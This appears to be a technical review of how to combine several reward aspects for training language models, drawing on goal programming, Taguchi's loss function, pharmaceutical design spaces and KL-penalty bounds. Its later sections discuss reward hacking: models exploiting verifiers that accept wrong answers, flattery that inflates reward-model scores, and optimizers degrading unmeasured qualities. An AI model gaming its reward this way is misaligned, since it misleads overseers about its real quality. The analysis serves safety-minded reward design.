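where $f_i(x)$ is the level that plan $x$ achieves, $n_i$ is the shortfall and $p_i$ is the excess. Neither can be negative, and at least one of them is zero. If the goal is "at least $t_i$", only the shortfall is unwanted. If it is "at most $t_i$", only the excess is. If it is "exactly $t_i$", both are.

Weighted goal programming minimizes a weighted sum of the unwanted deviations from the targets, usually after dividing each deviation by its target because the goals have different units. The strictly ordered form first minimizes the deviation from the most important goal, then uses the next goal only to choose among plans that tie on the first. A third form minimizes the largest weighted deviation.

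González-Pachón and Romero reproduce an example from the 1961 book. A factory makes $x_1$ units of product A and $x_2$ units of product B, subject to the machine limits $3x_1+2x_2\le 12$ and $5x_1\le 10$. The goals are to make 8 units in total and 4 more units of B than of A. The machines can make at most 6 units in total, so no plan meets the first goal. The table gives the best plan under five versions of the method, where deviations from the goals are not divided by the targets.

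| Unwanted deviations | How they count | A | B | Total output | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls | Equal weights | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shortfalls and excesses | Equal weights | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Shortfalls and excesses | Output first | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shortfalls and excesses | Lead first | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Shortfalls and excesses | Largest one only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

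If only shortfalls count, the factory should make six units of B. Output is then 2 units short of its goal, and the extra lead isn't penalized. If excesses count too, the mixed plan is better, because its deviations add up to 2.4 rather than 4. It produces 0.4 units less output but removes the excess lead. The two versions therefore have different solutions, although González-Pachón and Romero present them as one problem rewritten.

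The weighted form is compensatory, like the sum of desirabilities in the tyre comparison. González-Pachón and Romero warn that it can produce results extremely biased against one goal, while the largest-deviation form gives balanced results that can be poor overall. In the exact version of the factory problem, the weighted form misses the first goal by 2.4 and meets the second, while the largest-deviation form misses both by 2.

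A strict priority order prevents success on a lower goal from making up for a shortfall on a higher one, but it can leave the lower goals with no influence. In 1989, Amador and Romero examined more than 20 published applications and found that all but one had at least one priority level that made no difference to the result. This happens easily when a target is so high that only one plan comes closest to it. If a reward designer puts correctness first and brevity second, brevity matters only among responses that tie on correctness. If many responses can reach the correctness target, brevity can decide among them.

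Jones and Tamiz (2010) observe in *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency* that goal programming mixes satisficing with optimizing. The targets come from Simon's idea of satisficing, but while any goal is unmet, the method searches for the smallest deviation as thoroughly as a maximizing method would.

### When another plan is better on every aspect

The standard criticism of goal programming is that, as Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992) put it in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, "we receive exactly what we ask for even if we could get something better." Suppose the factory has modest goals, an output of at least 4 and a lead of at least 2. One unit of A and three of B give exactly 4 and 2, while six units of B give 6 and 6, which is better on both. Neither plan has an unwanted deviation, so the method may stop at the first.

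An ambitious target doesn't always prevent this. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two quantities to be minimized, with targets of 0 and 3. The first can't go below 1, so it can't meet its target. Goal programming accepts values of 1 and 3, although 1 and 2 are possible.

The simplest fix adds a final priority level that maximizes the sum of the wanted deviations, such as extra output, among the plans that tie on everything else. Ogryczak and Lahoda describe a more thorough fix, the reference-point method, which puts a negative weight on results better than the target, so exceeding a target lowers the total penalty. Both fixes select six units of B in the factory example.

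The unrepaired method misses an available improvement if the scores are accurate. But if they are unreliable, the higher scores may come from errors, and the repair restores the reward for exceeding the target. Making that reward tiny doesn't help much, because once all responses meet the goals, it is the only thing that distinguishes them, and GRPO magnifies it to full size.

On the other hand, a response that scores higher on every aspect is more likely to be actually better than one that scores higher on a single aspect. A single flaw can explain all the higher scores only if every measure shares it. A program's test results and its running time probably don't share a flaw, but two reward models trained on the same people's comparisons may both favour flattery. A designer can therefore repair the method by rewarding scores above the target only on the reliable aspects.

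González-Pachón and Romero give another reason to tolerate the loss. In engineering design, solutions that no alternative beats can be very unstable, so a stable solution may be preferable even if it scores lower.

### Four instructions about one aspect

A designer can give an optimizer four easily confused instructions about an aspect. The table shows the reward each instruction gives at five levels of an aspect measured from 0 to 10.

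| Instruction | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach at least 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay within 5 to 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Come as close as possible to 6 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Earn nothing beyond 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A threshold such as "reach at least 6" doesn't directly reward raising a score from 6 to 9, but the optimizer may still raise it if this improves another aspect. A pass-or-fail reward gives no guidance below 6, since scores of 2 and 5 receive the same reward.

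Goal programming avoids this by penalizing the shortfall, which gives −4, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting 6 from the capped rewards, which stop rising at 6, gives the same numbers, so an "at least" goal in goal programming amounts to a cap. A threshold in Simon's sense is stricter, because an option below it is unacceptable whatever its other merits. With a cap in a weighted sum, the optimizer can stay at 2 if the other aspects add enough reward, and it can also go above 6 without penalty.

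An acceptable range penalizes overshooting but lets the optimizer move freely within it. If longer answers score better on some other aspect, a length range of 100 to 200 words will tend to produce answers of nearly 200. Both ends of the range therefore have to be acceptable to the designer.

A target leaves no such freedom, because every departure from it is penalized. The optimizer will therefore give up other things to hit the target exactly, as the factory gave up output to remove an excess lead. When the score is noisy, moving from 5.9 to 6 may not be a real improvement.

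When many responses earn the same reward, a KL penalty makes the reference policy determine which of them the model writes, because responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Without the penalty, those proportions can drift.

All four instructions apply to the measured score rather than to true quality. If flattery raises a response's helpfulness score from 5 to 6, the response meets the threshold, hits the target and receives the full capped reward.

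## What industrial practice shows about targets and ranges

Manufacturers have traditionally counted every part within its limits as equally good and every part outside them as a defect. The engineer Genichi Taguchi instead counted any distance from the target as a loss. The traditional rule corresponds to setting an acceptable range for a reward aspect, and Taguchi's corresponds to setting a target.

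### Taguchi's loss function

Taguchi measured quality by the losses a product causes after it leaves the factory, including repairs, wasted time and pollution. For a measurement $y$ with target $m$, he set the loss at

$$L(y)=k(y-m)^2,$$

where $k$ converts squared distance into money. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, give the example of a resistor that should have 5 ohms, plus or minus 0.1. If a resistor at either limit causes a loss of $0.30, then $k$ is $30 per squared ohm. The traditional rule accepts a resistor of 5.099 ohms and rejects one of 5.101, though there is hardly any difference between them. Taguchi's formula puts their losses at 29.4 and 30.6 cents.

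If a factory's output has average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss is $k[\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2]$. The table applies this formula to three ways of filling the same range.

| Resistors produced | Within limits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 5 ohms, standard deviation 0.033 | 99.7% | 3.3 cents |
| Spread evenly from 4.9 to 5.1 ohms | 100% | 10 cents |
| All at 5.1 ohms | 100% | 30 cents |

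By the traditional rule, the first factory is the worst of the three. By Taguchi's, it is easily the best.

The ranking depends on the quadratic formula, which is a working assumption. UMass Lowell's *Taguchi's Quality Philosophy* describes the customer's loss as "often approximately proportional" to the squared distance from the target. The assumption is reasonable close to the target, because almost any smooth curve looks quadratic near its lowest point, but it may be badly wrong further out.

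When larger values of a measurement $y$ are better, Taguchi used the loss $L=k/y^2$. Maghsoodloo and colleagues invented data for two cable suppliers whose samples all reach the minimum strength of 1,400 pounds per square inch. With a loss of $5,000 at that minimum, the average losses are $3,855 and $2,701 per cable, so the suppliers differ although neither has delivered a defect. The loss keeps falling as strength increases, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Doubling a cable's strength from the minimum reduces the loss by $3,750, and doubling it again reduces the loss by only $938. A reward designer could use such a curve to limit the total gain from one aspect while still rewarding every improvement.

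### The Sony televisions

The best-known evidence for targets is a story about two Sony factories, one in Japan and one in San Diego. In Riemer's (2002) version, the colour density of one plant's televisions was spread evenly across the permitted range, while the other's clustered around the target. Customers were happier with the sets clustered around the target, and those sets had lower warranty costs.

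The story is often told but poorly documented. Riemer's account, a student summary, gives no satisfaction scores, warranty costs or source. Accendo Reliability takes the story from "Robust Quality", an article by Taguchi and Don Clausing, so it comes from the main advocate of the method it supports. Even with good figures, two factories in different countries would differ in more than how closely they kept to a target. The threefold gap between the first two rows of the resistor table does not confirm the story either, because it follows from the assumed formula.

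Taguchi and Clausing also made arguments that don't depend on the Sony example. According to Cannella (2001)'s summary of their 1990 article, managers who have a range settle for results anywhere inside it, and may set it wider than necessary to avoid the cost of fixing the process. Taguchi and Clausing also preferred a process that misses its target by a consistent amount to one that scatters around it, because engineers can correct a constant error by adjusting the machine.

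### Why an optimizer settles at the edge

Nobody at the first Sony plant was trying to make televisions near the limits, but an optimizer can often score higher by moving toward one. Suppose that raising a measurement $y$ by one unit adds $g$ points on some other aspect. Inside an acceptable range, raising $y$ carries no penalty, so the optimizer keeps raising it to the upper limit, however small $g$ is.

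With a quadratic penalty around a target $m$, the optimizer maximizes $gy-k(y-m)^2$ and stops at

$$y=m+\frac{g}{2k}.$$

The optimizer still leaves the target, because the first small step away adds almost no penalty, but the distance it drifts is proportional to the gain. With a linear penalty, such as a Derringer–Suich ramp with exponent 1 in a sum, the optimizer stays exactly on target if each unit away adds a penalty of more than $g$, and goes all the way to the limit if each unit adds less.

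Costa, Pereira and Tanco (2010) analyse the chemical reaction from Kuhn's desirability example, in which conversion should be high and thermal activity should be between 55 and 60, ideally 57.5. Among their solutions are these two:

| | Conversion (%) | Thermal activity |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 95.19 | 57.50 |
| At the edge | 98.04 | 55.00 |

The second is the best option if all activity values from 55 to 60 count as equally good. It gains less than three points of conversion and uses up the whole margin on activity.

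That margin allowed for variation between batches, whose activity differs from the prediction with a standard deviation of about 1.2. At a predicted activity of 57.5, about 96% of batches fall between 55 and 60. At 55.00, half of them fall below the lower limit. To keep about 95% of batches within the range, the engineer would have to hold the predicted activity between roughly 57 and 58, so the range for individual batches becomes something close to a target for the average.

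### Predicted averages and real batches

The usual desirability method scores the predicted average of each measurement, so a recipe whose predicted averages are all within the limits can still produce many bad batches. In the tyre data, Derringer and Suich's formulas predict that the recipe for runs 15 to 20 meets all four specifications, but four of those six batches failed one of them.

Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) recommends calculating the probability that the next batch will meet all its specifications at once. One way is to simulate new experimental data from the fitted formulas, refit the formulas to that data, and repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The differences between the refitted formulas show how uncertain the predictions are. The analyst then adds the ordinary variation between batches and calculates the share of simulated batches that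 meet every specification.

The simulation has to include correlations between the measurements, because the probability of meeting all the specifications can't be calculated from the separate probabilities alone. Suppose a product has four specifications and meets each with a probability of 90%. If the failures are independent, 66% of batches meet all four. If all the failures occur in the same batches, 90% do, and if no batch fails more than one specification, 60% do.

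Pharma Manufacturing describes an early study of a drug's synthesis in which chemists varied temperature, pressure, the amount of catalyst and reaction time. The product had to be more than 95% pure and stay below separate limits on three unwanted substances. Even at the best settings, the probability of meeting all four specifications was about 60% to 70%. According to a more detailed analysis, a larger experiment combined with a 30% reduction in process variation would have raised that probability to 95% or more. A better formula for combining the scores could not have done this, because the problem was too little data and too much variation.

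The tyre example has a similar weakness. NIST calls the fit of the modulus formula "quite poor". The formula explains 71% of the variation among the 20 batches, or 46% after adjusting for the number of terms. Correcting the sulfur signs in NIST's table raises these figures only to 74% and 51%. The corrected formula's typical error is about 330, but the standard deviation among batches made from the same recipe is only 100, so most of the error comes from the formula rather than from random variation in the rubber.

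At Derringer and Suich's optimum, the predicted modulus of 1,300 has the maximum desirability of 1.00. But it is only 300 above the minimum acceptable value, which is less than one typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the real modulus has almost a one-in-five chance of falling below that minimum. TIBCO's *Bayesian Reliability Optimization for Continuous Response Example* analyzes the same data with a method that accounts for such errors. The method searches for the recipe most likely to exceed a chosen composite desirability, instead of the one with the highest predicted value.

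An easier safeguard is to make the product and measure it. NIST stresses these confirmatory runs, especially when the formulas fit badly. Kraber (2023), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Multi-Response Optimization*, a guide for users of Stat-Ease's software, gives the same advice. She also tells engineers to look through all the solutions that meet their goals, because one with a lower desirability may be cheaper or easier to make.

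### Design spaces for medicines

Drug regulation officially uses acceptable ranges. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) develops common standards for drug regulators and manufacturers. Its guideline Q8 defines a design space as the combinations of materials and process settings "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". A manufacturer can make changes within an approved design space without applying to the regulator.

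These ranges apply to process settings, such as temperature or reaction time, whereas the specifications apply to the product. The manufacturer can vary the settings within these ranges because it has shown that the medicine still meets its specifications when they vary. It therefore has to show this at the edges of the ranges too, since making production cheaper or faster may well move the settings there.

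The definition does not specify how much assurance is enough. A common shortcut includes every setting where all predicted averages meet their specifications. Lief (2009), in *The ICH Q8 Definition of Design Space*, compared this with the probability calculation and found that the shortcut makes design spaces too large. It includes settings where a predicted average is exactly at its limit, even though about half the batches made there fail that specification. If two independent averages are at their limits, about three quarters of batches fail at least one specification. The approach proposed in Pharma Manufacturing includes only settings with an acceptably high probability of meeting all specifications together. In some of Lief's cases, even the best settings did not have a high probability of doing so.

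A KL penalty also keeps an optimizer close to a reference policy, but no one has tested the responses that lie within a given distance of that policy.

### Does the method of combining scores matter?

Engineers can choose among many ways to combine several measurements. Kim and Lin's maximin method maximizes the lowest desirability, so it is a conjunctive rule. Vining's loss function extends Taguchi's idea to several measurements:

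$$\text{expected loss}=(\hat{y}-\theta)^{T}C(\hat{y}-\theta)+\text{trace}(C\,\Sigma_{\hat{y}}).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ lists the predictions, $\theta$ the targets and $C$ the penalties for missing them, including any extra penalty when two measurements are off target together. The second term penalizes uncertain predictions, whose variances and correlations are in $\Sigma_{\hat{y}}$. In the chemical reaction, Costa and colleagues find that Vining's method gives an activity of 58.27 instead of 57.50, with almost the same conversion. But its settings are closer to the centre of the tested region, where the predictions are more reliable.

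Costa, Pereira and Lourenço (2011) compare maximin with a rule that divides each measurement's distance from its target by the width of its permitted range, then adds up the results. The second rule is compensatory, much like weighted goal programming. In one example, engineers making tiny gas bubbles in a liquid wanted high stability, a low volume ratio, a temperature near 30 and a temperature standard deviation below 2.00.

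| Method | Stability | Volume ratio | Temperature | Standard deviation of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, averages only | 5.10 | 0.34 | 25.4 | **3.92** |
| Maximin, averages and standard deviations | 4.97 | 0.37 | 26.4 | 1.64 |
| Sum of distances, averages and standard deviations | 5.08 | 0.39 | 26.4 | 1.23 |

The first version of maximin produced almost twice the permitted variation in temperature because it did not score variation. Once variation was scored, both rules kept it within the limit. A conjunctive rule protects only the aspects it includes, and in this example adding the missing aspect mattered more than which rule was used.

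In a second example, from thin-film coating, the sum of distances gave nearly the same result as an established loss function. Costa, Pereira and Lourenço conclude that methods with different theoretical foundations do not give significantly different results. They see choosing the weights as a harder problem, since engineers can rarely predict how changing a weight will change the solution.

Two examples are not enough for such a general conclusion. Costa, Pereira and Lourenço also judge the methods partly by total distance from the targets, which is almost the same quantity their own rule minimizes. And the results are predictions from fitted formulas, so the comparison can't show which method would have made a better product. In *Multiresponse problems*, Costa and Lourenço (2016) still found that nobody had thoroughly explored how the many available methods perform.

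The tyre batches also count against the conclusion, because the sum of desirabilities and the geometric mean ranked different batches first. The rules probably agree when some option does reasonably well on everything. They are more likely to disagree when one option is excellent on most aspects and unacceptable on another. A language model that can write short, well-formatted wrong answers can produce many such options.

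### What carries over to AI training

The reason for settling at the edge of a range and the warning about averages both apply to language models. If half of a model's answers are 50 words long and half are 250, they average 150 words, but none falls within a range of 100 to 200. Training that scores each response separately penalizes this, but a report of average scores doesn't show it.

The engineers' safeguards depend on conditions that language-model training lacks. The studies above each varied three to eight factors, usually within a region that the experiments had covered. A language model can produce an enormous variety of texts, including kinds absent from the reward model's training data. The reward model's error on those texts is not ordinary scatter, so a designer cannot estimate it by repeating a measurement and then cover it with a safety margin.

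A tyre engineer who doubts a prediction can make the tyre and test its wear. The recipe may exploit an error in the prediction formula, and the wear test can reveal this because it doesn't use that formula. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a measure that played no part in training, such as the judgment of people who check the answers carefully. Scoring fresh responses with the reward model used in training is not equivalent, because a language model over-optimized against that reward model gets high scores on new prompts too.

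## What can be proved about bounded rewards

If the reward is bounded and training includes a KL penalty, there is a mathematical limit on how much more often the optimal policy produces any given response than the reference policy does. A designer doesn't need to know how large the reward model's errors are to rely on this limit, which holds whatever is wrong with the response.

### How much more likely a response can become

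Write $R(y)$ for the total reward of response $y$. In full, the earlier formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\right],$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $R$ always lies between 0 and 1. The exponential is then at most $e^{1/\beta}$, and $Z$ is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. Therefore

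$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

The same limit applies to any category of responses, including one that no aspect measures, but only if the reward has an upper bound. If the reference policy gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of its responses and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy does so in at most 0.27%.

With a weak penalty the limit is useless. At $\beta=0.1$ it allows a factor of about 22,000, enough to turn 0.1% into 100%. Pass-or-fail rewards do much better. If the reference policy passes with probability $p$, then $Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$, and each passing response becomes more likely by the factor

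$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}<\frac{1}{p}.$$

The table shows the best policy when the reference policy passes 5% of the time and produces some unmeasured harm 0.1% of the time. It assumes the worst case, in which every harmful response passes.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Pass rate | Factor for passing responses | Harm | General limit $e^{1/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.25% | 2.7 |
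| 0.5 | 28% | 5.6 | 0.56% | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 17.7 | 1.8% | 148 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 20.0 | 2.0% | 22,026 |

However weak the penalty becomes, the factor stays below 20 and the harm below 2%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the penalty weakens, the best policy approaches a "filtered model", which is the reference policy with all failing responses removed and the probabilities of the others divided by their total, $p$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log(1/p)$, or about 3.0 here.

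Simon's kind of search produces the filtered model without training. A program draws responses from the reference policy and keeps the first one that passes, which takes 20 draws on average at a 5% pass rate.

A small KL divergence alone would not give the same protection. A policy at a divergence of 3.0 could produce the 0.1% harm in up to 53% of its responses by putting all its extra probability on those harmful responses. The filtered model can't do this because it multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same number.

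Filtering raises the share of harmful responses only if they pass the check more often than harmless ones. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* (2026) gives the exact share of any category of responses in the filtered model. It is the reference probability that a response is in the category and passes, divided by the reference probability that a response passes. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses are harmful and 5% of all its responses pass. If harmful responses also pass 5% of the time, their share stays at 0.1%. If they pass half the time, it rises to 1%.

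### Tighter ranges, more aspects and weighted sums

The $1/p$ limit also applies to graded rewards, where $p is the share of reference responses that earn the maximum reward. Those responses alone contribute $p\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ to $Z$, so no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/p$. Caps and acceptable ranges therefore help, because many responses can earn the maximum reward. With a sharply peaked target curve, few reference responses hit the target exactly, so the $1/p$ limit gives hardly any protection and only the general limit $e^{1/\beta}$ remains.

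Tightening a range weakens the guarantee. If 40% of reference responses fall within a length range, a harm can become at most 2.5 times as likely as under the reference policy. If only 4% do, the limit rises to 25 times. Adding aspects can have the same effect. Suppose there are four aspects and the reference policy passes each one half the time. If the passes are independent, one response in 16 passes all four, so a harm that occurs in 0.1% of reference responses can rise to 1.6%. If the same responses pass all four, it can rise only to 0.2%.

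This weakens the guarantee but may improve safety. A new aspect that harmful responses usually fail will reduce harm even though it raises the limit. An aspect unrelated to the harm leaves the share of harmful responses unchanged.

A weighted sum gets the same limits, because it also lies between 0 and 1 when each score does and the weights add up to 1. If the scores are capped, the sum, the product and the minimum all reach their maximum on the same responses, those with full marks on every aspect. As the penalty weakens, all three rules lead to the same best policy, provided the reference policy sometimes earns full marks on everything. So the guarantee supports bounded curves but gives no reason to prefer a conjunctive rule.

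The product and the sum of the aspect rewards lead to different results on prompts where the reference policy never satisfies every aspect. With pass-or-fail aspects, the product is zero for every response, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for any check that the reference policy never passes. The sum is still higher for responses that pass most of the aspects, such as short, well-formatted wrong answers.

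Designers also have to check the pass rate of each prompt, because the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 9.9% and the other half 0.1%, and 0.1% of the responses in each half are harmful. The true limit is about 50% overall, because every passing response to the prompts with the lower pass rate could be harmful. Calculating the limit from the average pass rate of 5% would give only 2%.

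### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent with the same kind of guarantee. It sorts the available actions by score, takes the top fraction $q$ of some reference distribution, and picks at random from that fraction according to the reference probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a formal version of satisficing. The expected amount of any unmeasured harm is at most 10 times the amount under the reference distribution when $q=0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q=0.01$.

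The filtered model is a quantilizer with $q=p$, apart from ties at the threshold. A designer who sets acceptable ranges finds out only afterwards what share of responses pass. Setting $q$ instead fixes the limit in advance, and the threshold is then chosen to match. For example, a designer who wants a factor of at most 20 could sample reference responses to each prompt and place the threshold so that the top 5% pass.

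Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. To keep every possible harm within a factor of $1/q$, an agent may give no action more than $1/q$ times its reference probability. It then maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions this maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1. Those actions make up the top fraction $q$.

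Best-of-$n$ sampling also provides such a limit, even if the reward is unbounded. It raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of $n$, because the response has only $n$ chances to appear. Best-of-20 therefore has the same guarantee as a check with a 5% pass rate. The limit is much looser in Gao and colleagues' largest test, which used $n=60{,}000$ and so would allow a factor of 60,000.

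The guarantee also depends heavily on the reference distribution. If the reference policy produces a harm 5% of the time, a guarantee that allows 20 times that rate permits the harm every time. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, points out that the standard guarantee assumes the unmeasured part of an action's value can only be a loss. If half the reference responses mention their sources but no aspect rewards this, the top 5% might include none that do, and the benefit would disappear without breaking any limit.

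Repetition is another weakness that MIRI acknowledges. If a harm requires two unusual responses in a row, and each becomes 20 times as likely, the pair becomes 400 times as likely. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and the reference policy chooses at random. With $\beta=1$, ten rewarded actions in a row become about 45 times as likely as before. The factor keeps growing with the number of steps because the bound applies to the reward for each step rather than to the total. When the outcome depends only on what the model writes, bounding the total reward for the whole task restores the limit.

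### When training misses the best policy

These limits describe the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus penalty, and training may not reach that policy. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the policy close to the filtered model. Any policy that always passes gets the maximum reward, even one that always writes the same harmful response.

Keeping the penalty is not always enough. Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three symbols from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The starting model passes about 35% of the time, so no sequence should become more than 2.9 times as likely. But Dymetman restricts the trained model so that it chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. It then can't represent the filtered model, because it can't use the first symbol to choose the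 last.

With a very weak penalty, $\beta=0.01$, the trained model writes one sequence 99.6% of the time. That sequence is more than five times as likely as before training, well beyond the limit. This model can represent a policy that repeats a single sequence much more easily than one that spreads its probability across many passing sequences. Dymetman reports that an unrestricted version also collapses when gradient descent starts from the original model and the penalty is weak. These are toy models, so collapse in large language models is a prediction, but it is plausible because this kind of training often reduces the variety of a model's answers.

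*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies pass-or-fail checks that accept some wrong answers, which it calls hacks. If a reference policy is filtered to keep only accepted responses, correct answers and hacks stay in their original ratio, so a policy with 4.9% correct answers and 0.1% hacks would become one with 98% and 2%. Gradient training may not preserve this ratio. An update that makes correct answers more likely can increase the probability of hacks proportionally more, and as hacks make up more of the accepted responses, they have more influence on later updates. In the paper's language-model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell.

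They do prove a limit that holds throughout training. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, reward minus penalty never falls. The penalty can therefore never exceed the reward gained, which is at most $1-p$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{1-p}{\beta}.$$

A standard inequality then bounds the change in the probability of a hack by $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. This is a weak guarantee. To keep the change below 10 percentage points, the divergence must stay below 0.02. With a 5% pass rate, that requires a $\beta$ of about 48. The best policy would then pass 5.1% of the time, so the model would learn almost nothing.

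A more sophisticated penalty cannot fix this if it uses only information from the check. Moya and colleagues imagine swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on all the answers the check accepts. The check returns the same results and training proceeds identically, so any correction that reduces hacks in one case reduces correct answers in the other. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as human review of some of the accepted answers.

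### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely when a reward has no upper bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true quality is no better than the reference policy's.

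The construction raises the combined probability of all responses that score above a very high $t$ to $1/t$. This adds at least about one point to the average reward, whatever $t$ is. The table gives the KL divergence for two example distributions of scores under the reference policy.

| Score threshold $t$ | Probability after the change | KL if the tail is $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ (light) |
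|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, but not the light one, a policy can make the same gain while diverging less from the original policy by relying on rarer and more extreme responses. The heavy-tail policy behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so most of its answers are no better than before, and the whole gain comes from responses whose scores are probably errors.

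If a reward is bounded between 0 and 1, making some responses 0.01 percentage points more common can't raise the average reward by more than 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues note that either a bounded or a light-tailed reward prevents the failure.

The choice of threshold also matters. Suppose 10% of reference responses are good and score 6, one in 1,000 triggers an error and scores 100, and the rest score less than 6. Only about 1% of the responses that pass a threshold of 6 are errors, but raising the threshold to 7 leaves nothing but errors. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for independent errors with sufficiently heavy tails. They show that as the threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it falls back to the average for all responses.

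Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts with two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. The models are old and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but the results show no sign that heavy tails caused the over-optimization that people have measured.

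Kwa and colleagues suspect a different cause for the decline Gao and colleagues found. Their proof that a KL penalty works for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is unrelated to true quality. If the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad, quality can fall without any extreme scores. Bounding the reward doesn't remove that relationship, though a cap can remove the incentive to raise the score further.

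Bounding rewards also does harm when extreme values reflect real outcomes. Clipping a stock-trading program's rewards can give it no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Clipping does little damage when the score is only a stand-in for the real goal, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

### Aspects nobody measures

The unmeasured harm discussed so far has been a rare kind of response, but an unmeasured aspect can also get worse gradually because the measured aspects use up effort, time or space. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose score covers only some of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level.

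"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's score rises strictly with every measured attribute and the robot settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could take a little from an unmeasured attribute, give it to a measured one and score higher. Under further conditions, including that the minimum is low enough, the person ends up worse off than at the start. One example is a recommendation system that optimizes advertising revenue and engagement at the expense of content diversity and community well-being.

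The proof assumes that the score always increases with more of what it measures, so it does not cover caps or targets. In a toy example of what these change, a coding assistant divides ten units of effort among correctness, speed and readability, but nobody measures readability. True quality is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on one aspect helps less than the one before.

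| Reward | Correctness | Speed | Readability | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize correctness and speed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Targets of 3, slack goes to readability | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5.46 |
| Targets of 3, slack goes nowhere useful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.46 |

Maximizing puts all ten units into the measured aspects. Setting a target of 3 for each measured aspect leaves four units, and if they go to readability, the result is almost the best possible value of 5.48. But the reward is the same wherever those four units go. If training removes readable code for an unrelated reason, the targets don't restore it, and the result is worse than it would be under maximizing.

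Slack protects an unmeasured aspect only if something else keeps that aspect from getting worse. A KL penalty can do this when the reference policy already writes readable code, since passing responses then tend to keep their original proportions. It does not help if readable programs rarely pass. Raising the targets or adding more of them also reduces slack. Targets of 5 leave none, and adding two more measured aspects with targets of 3 each would bring the total effort required to 12 units.

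Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the unmeasured attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. They also suggest letting people revise the score regularly so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. For a reward designer, that would mean checking unmeasured qualities during training and adding an aspect for any that starts to decline.

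Even a score that includes every attribute people value can reward the wrong amount of one of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to such complete scores and finds conditions under which optimizing them can still be catastrophic.

### Targets for each response and targets on average

A length range can apply to each response or only to the average. If it applies only to the average, a model can meet it even when every response is either too short or too long.

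Controlling the average is right when the designer cares about a total. A company's computing bill depends on the average length of its model's answers, so a few long ones don't matter. Safety is different, because a cautious answer to one person doesn't make up for a dangerous answer to another.

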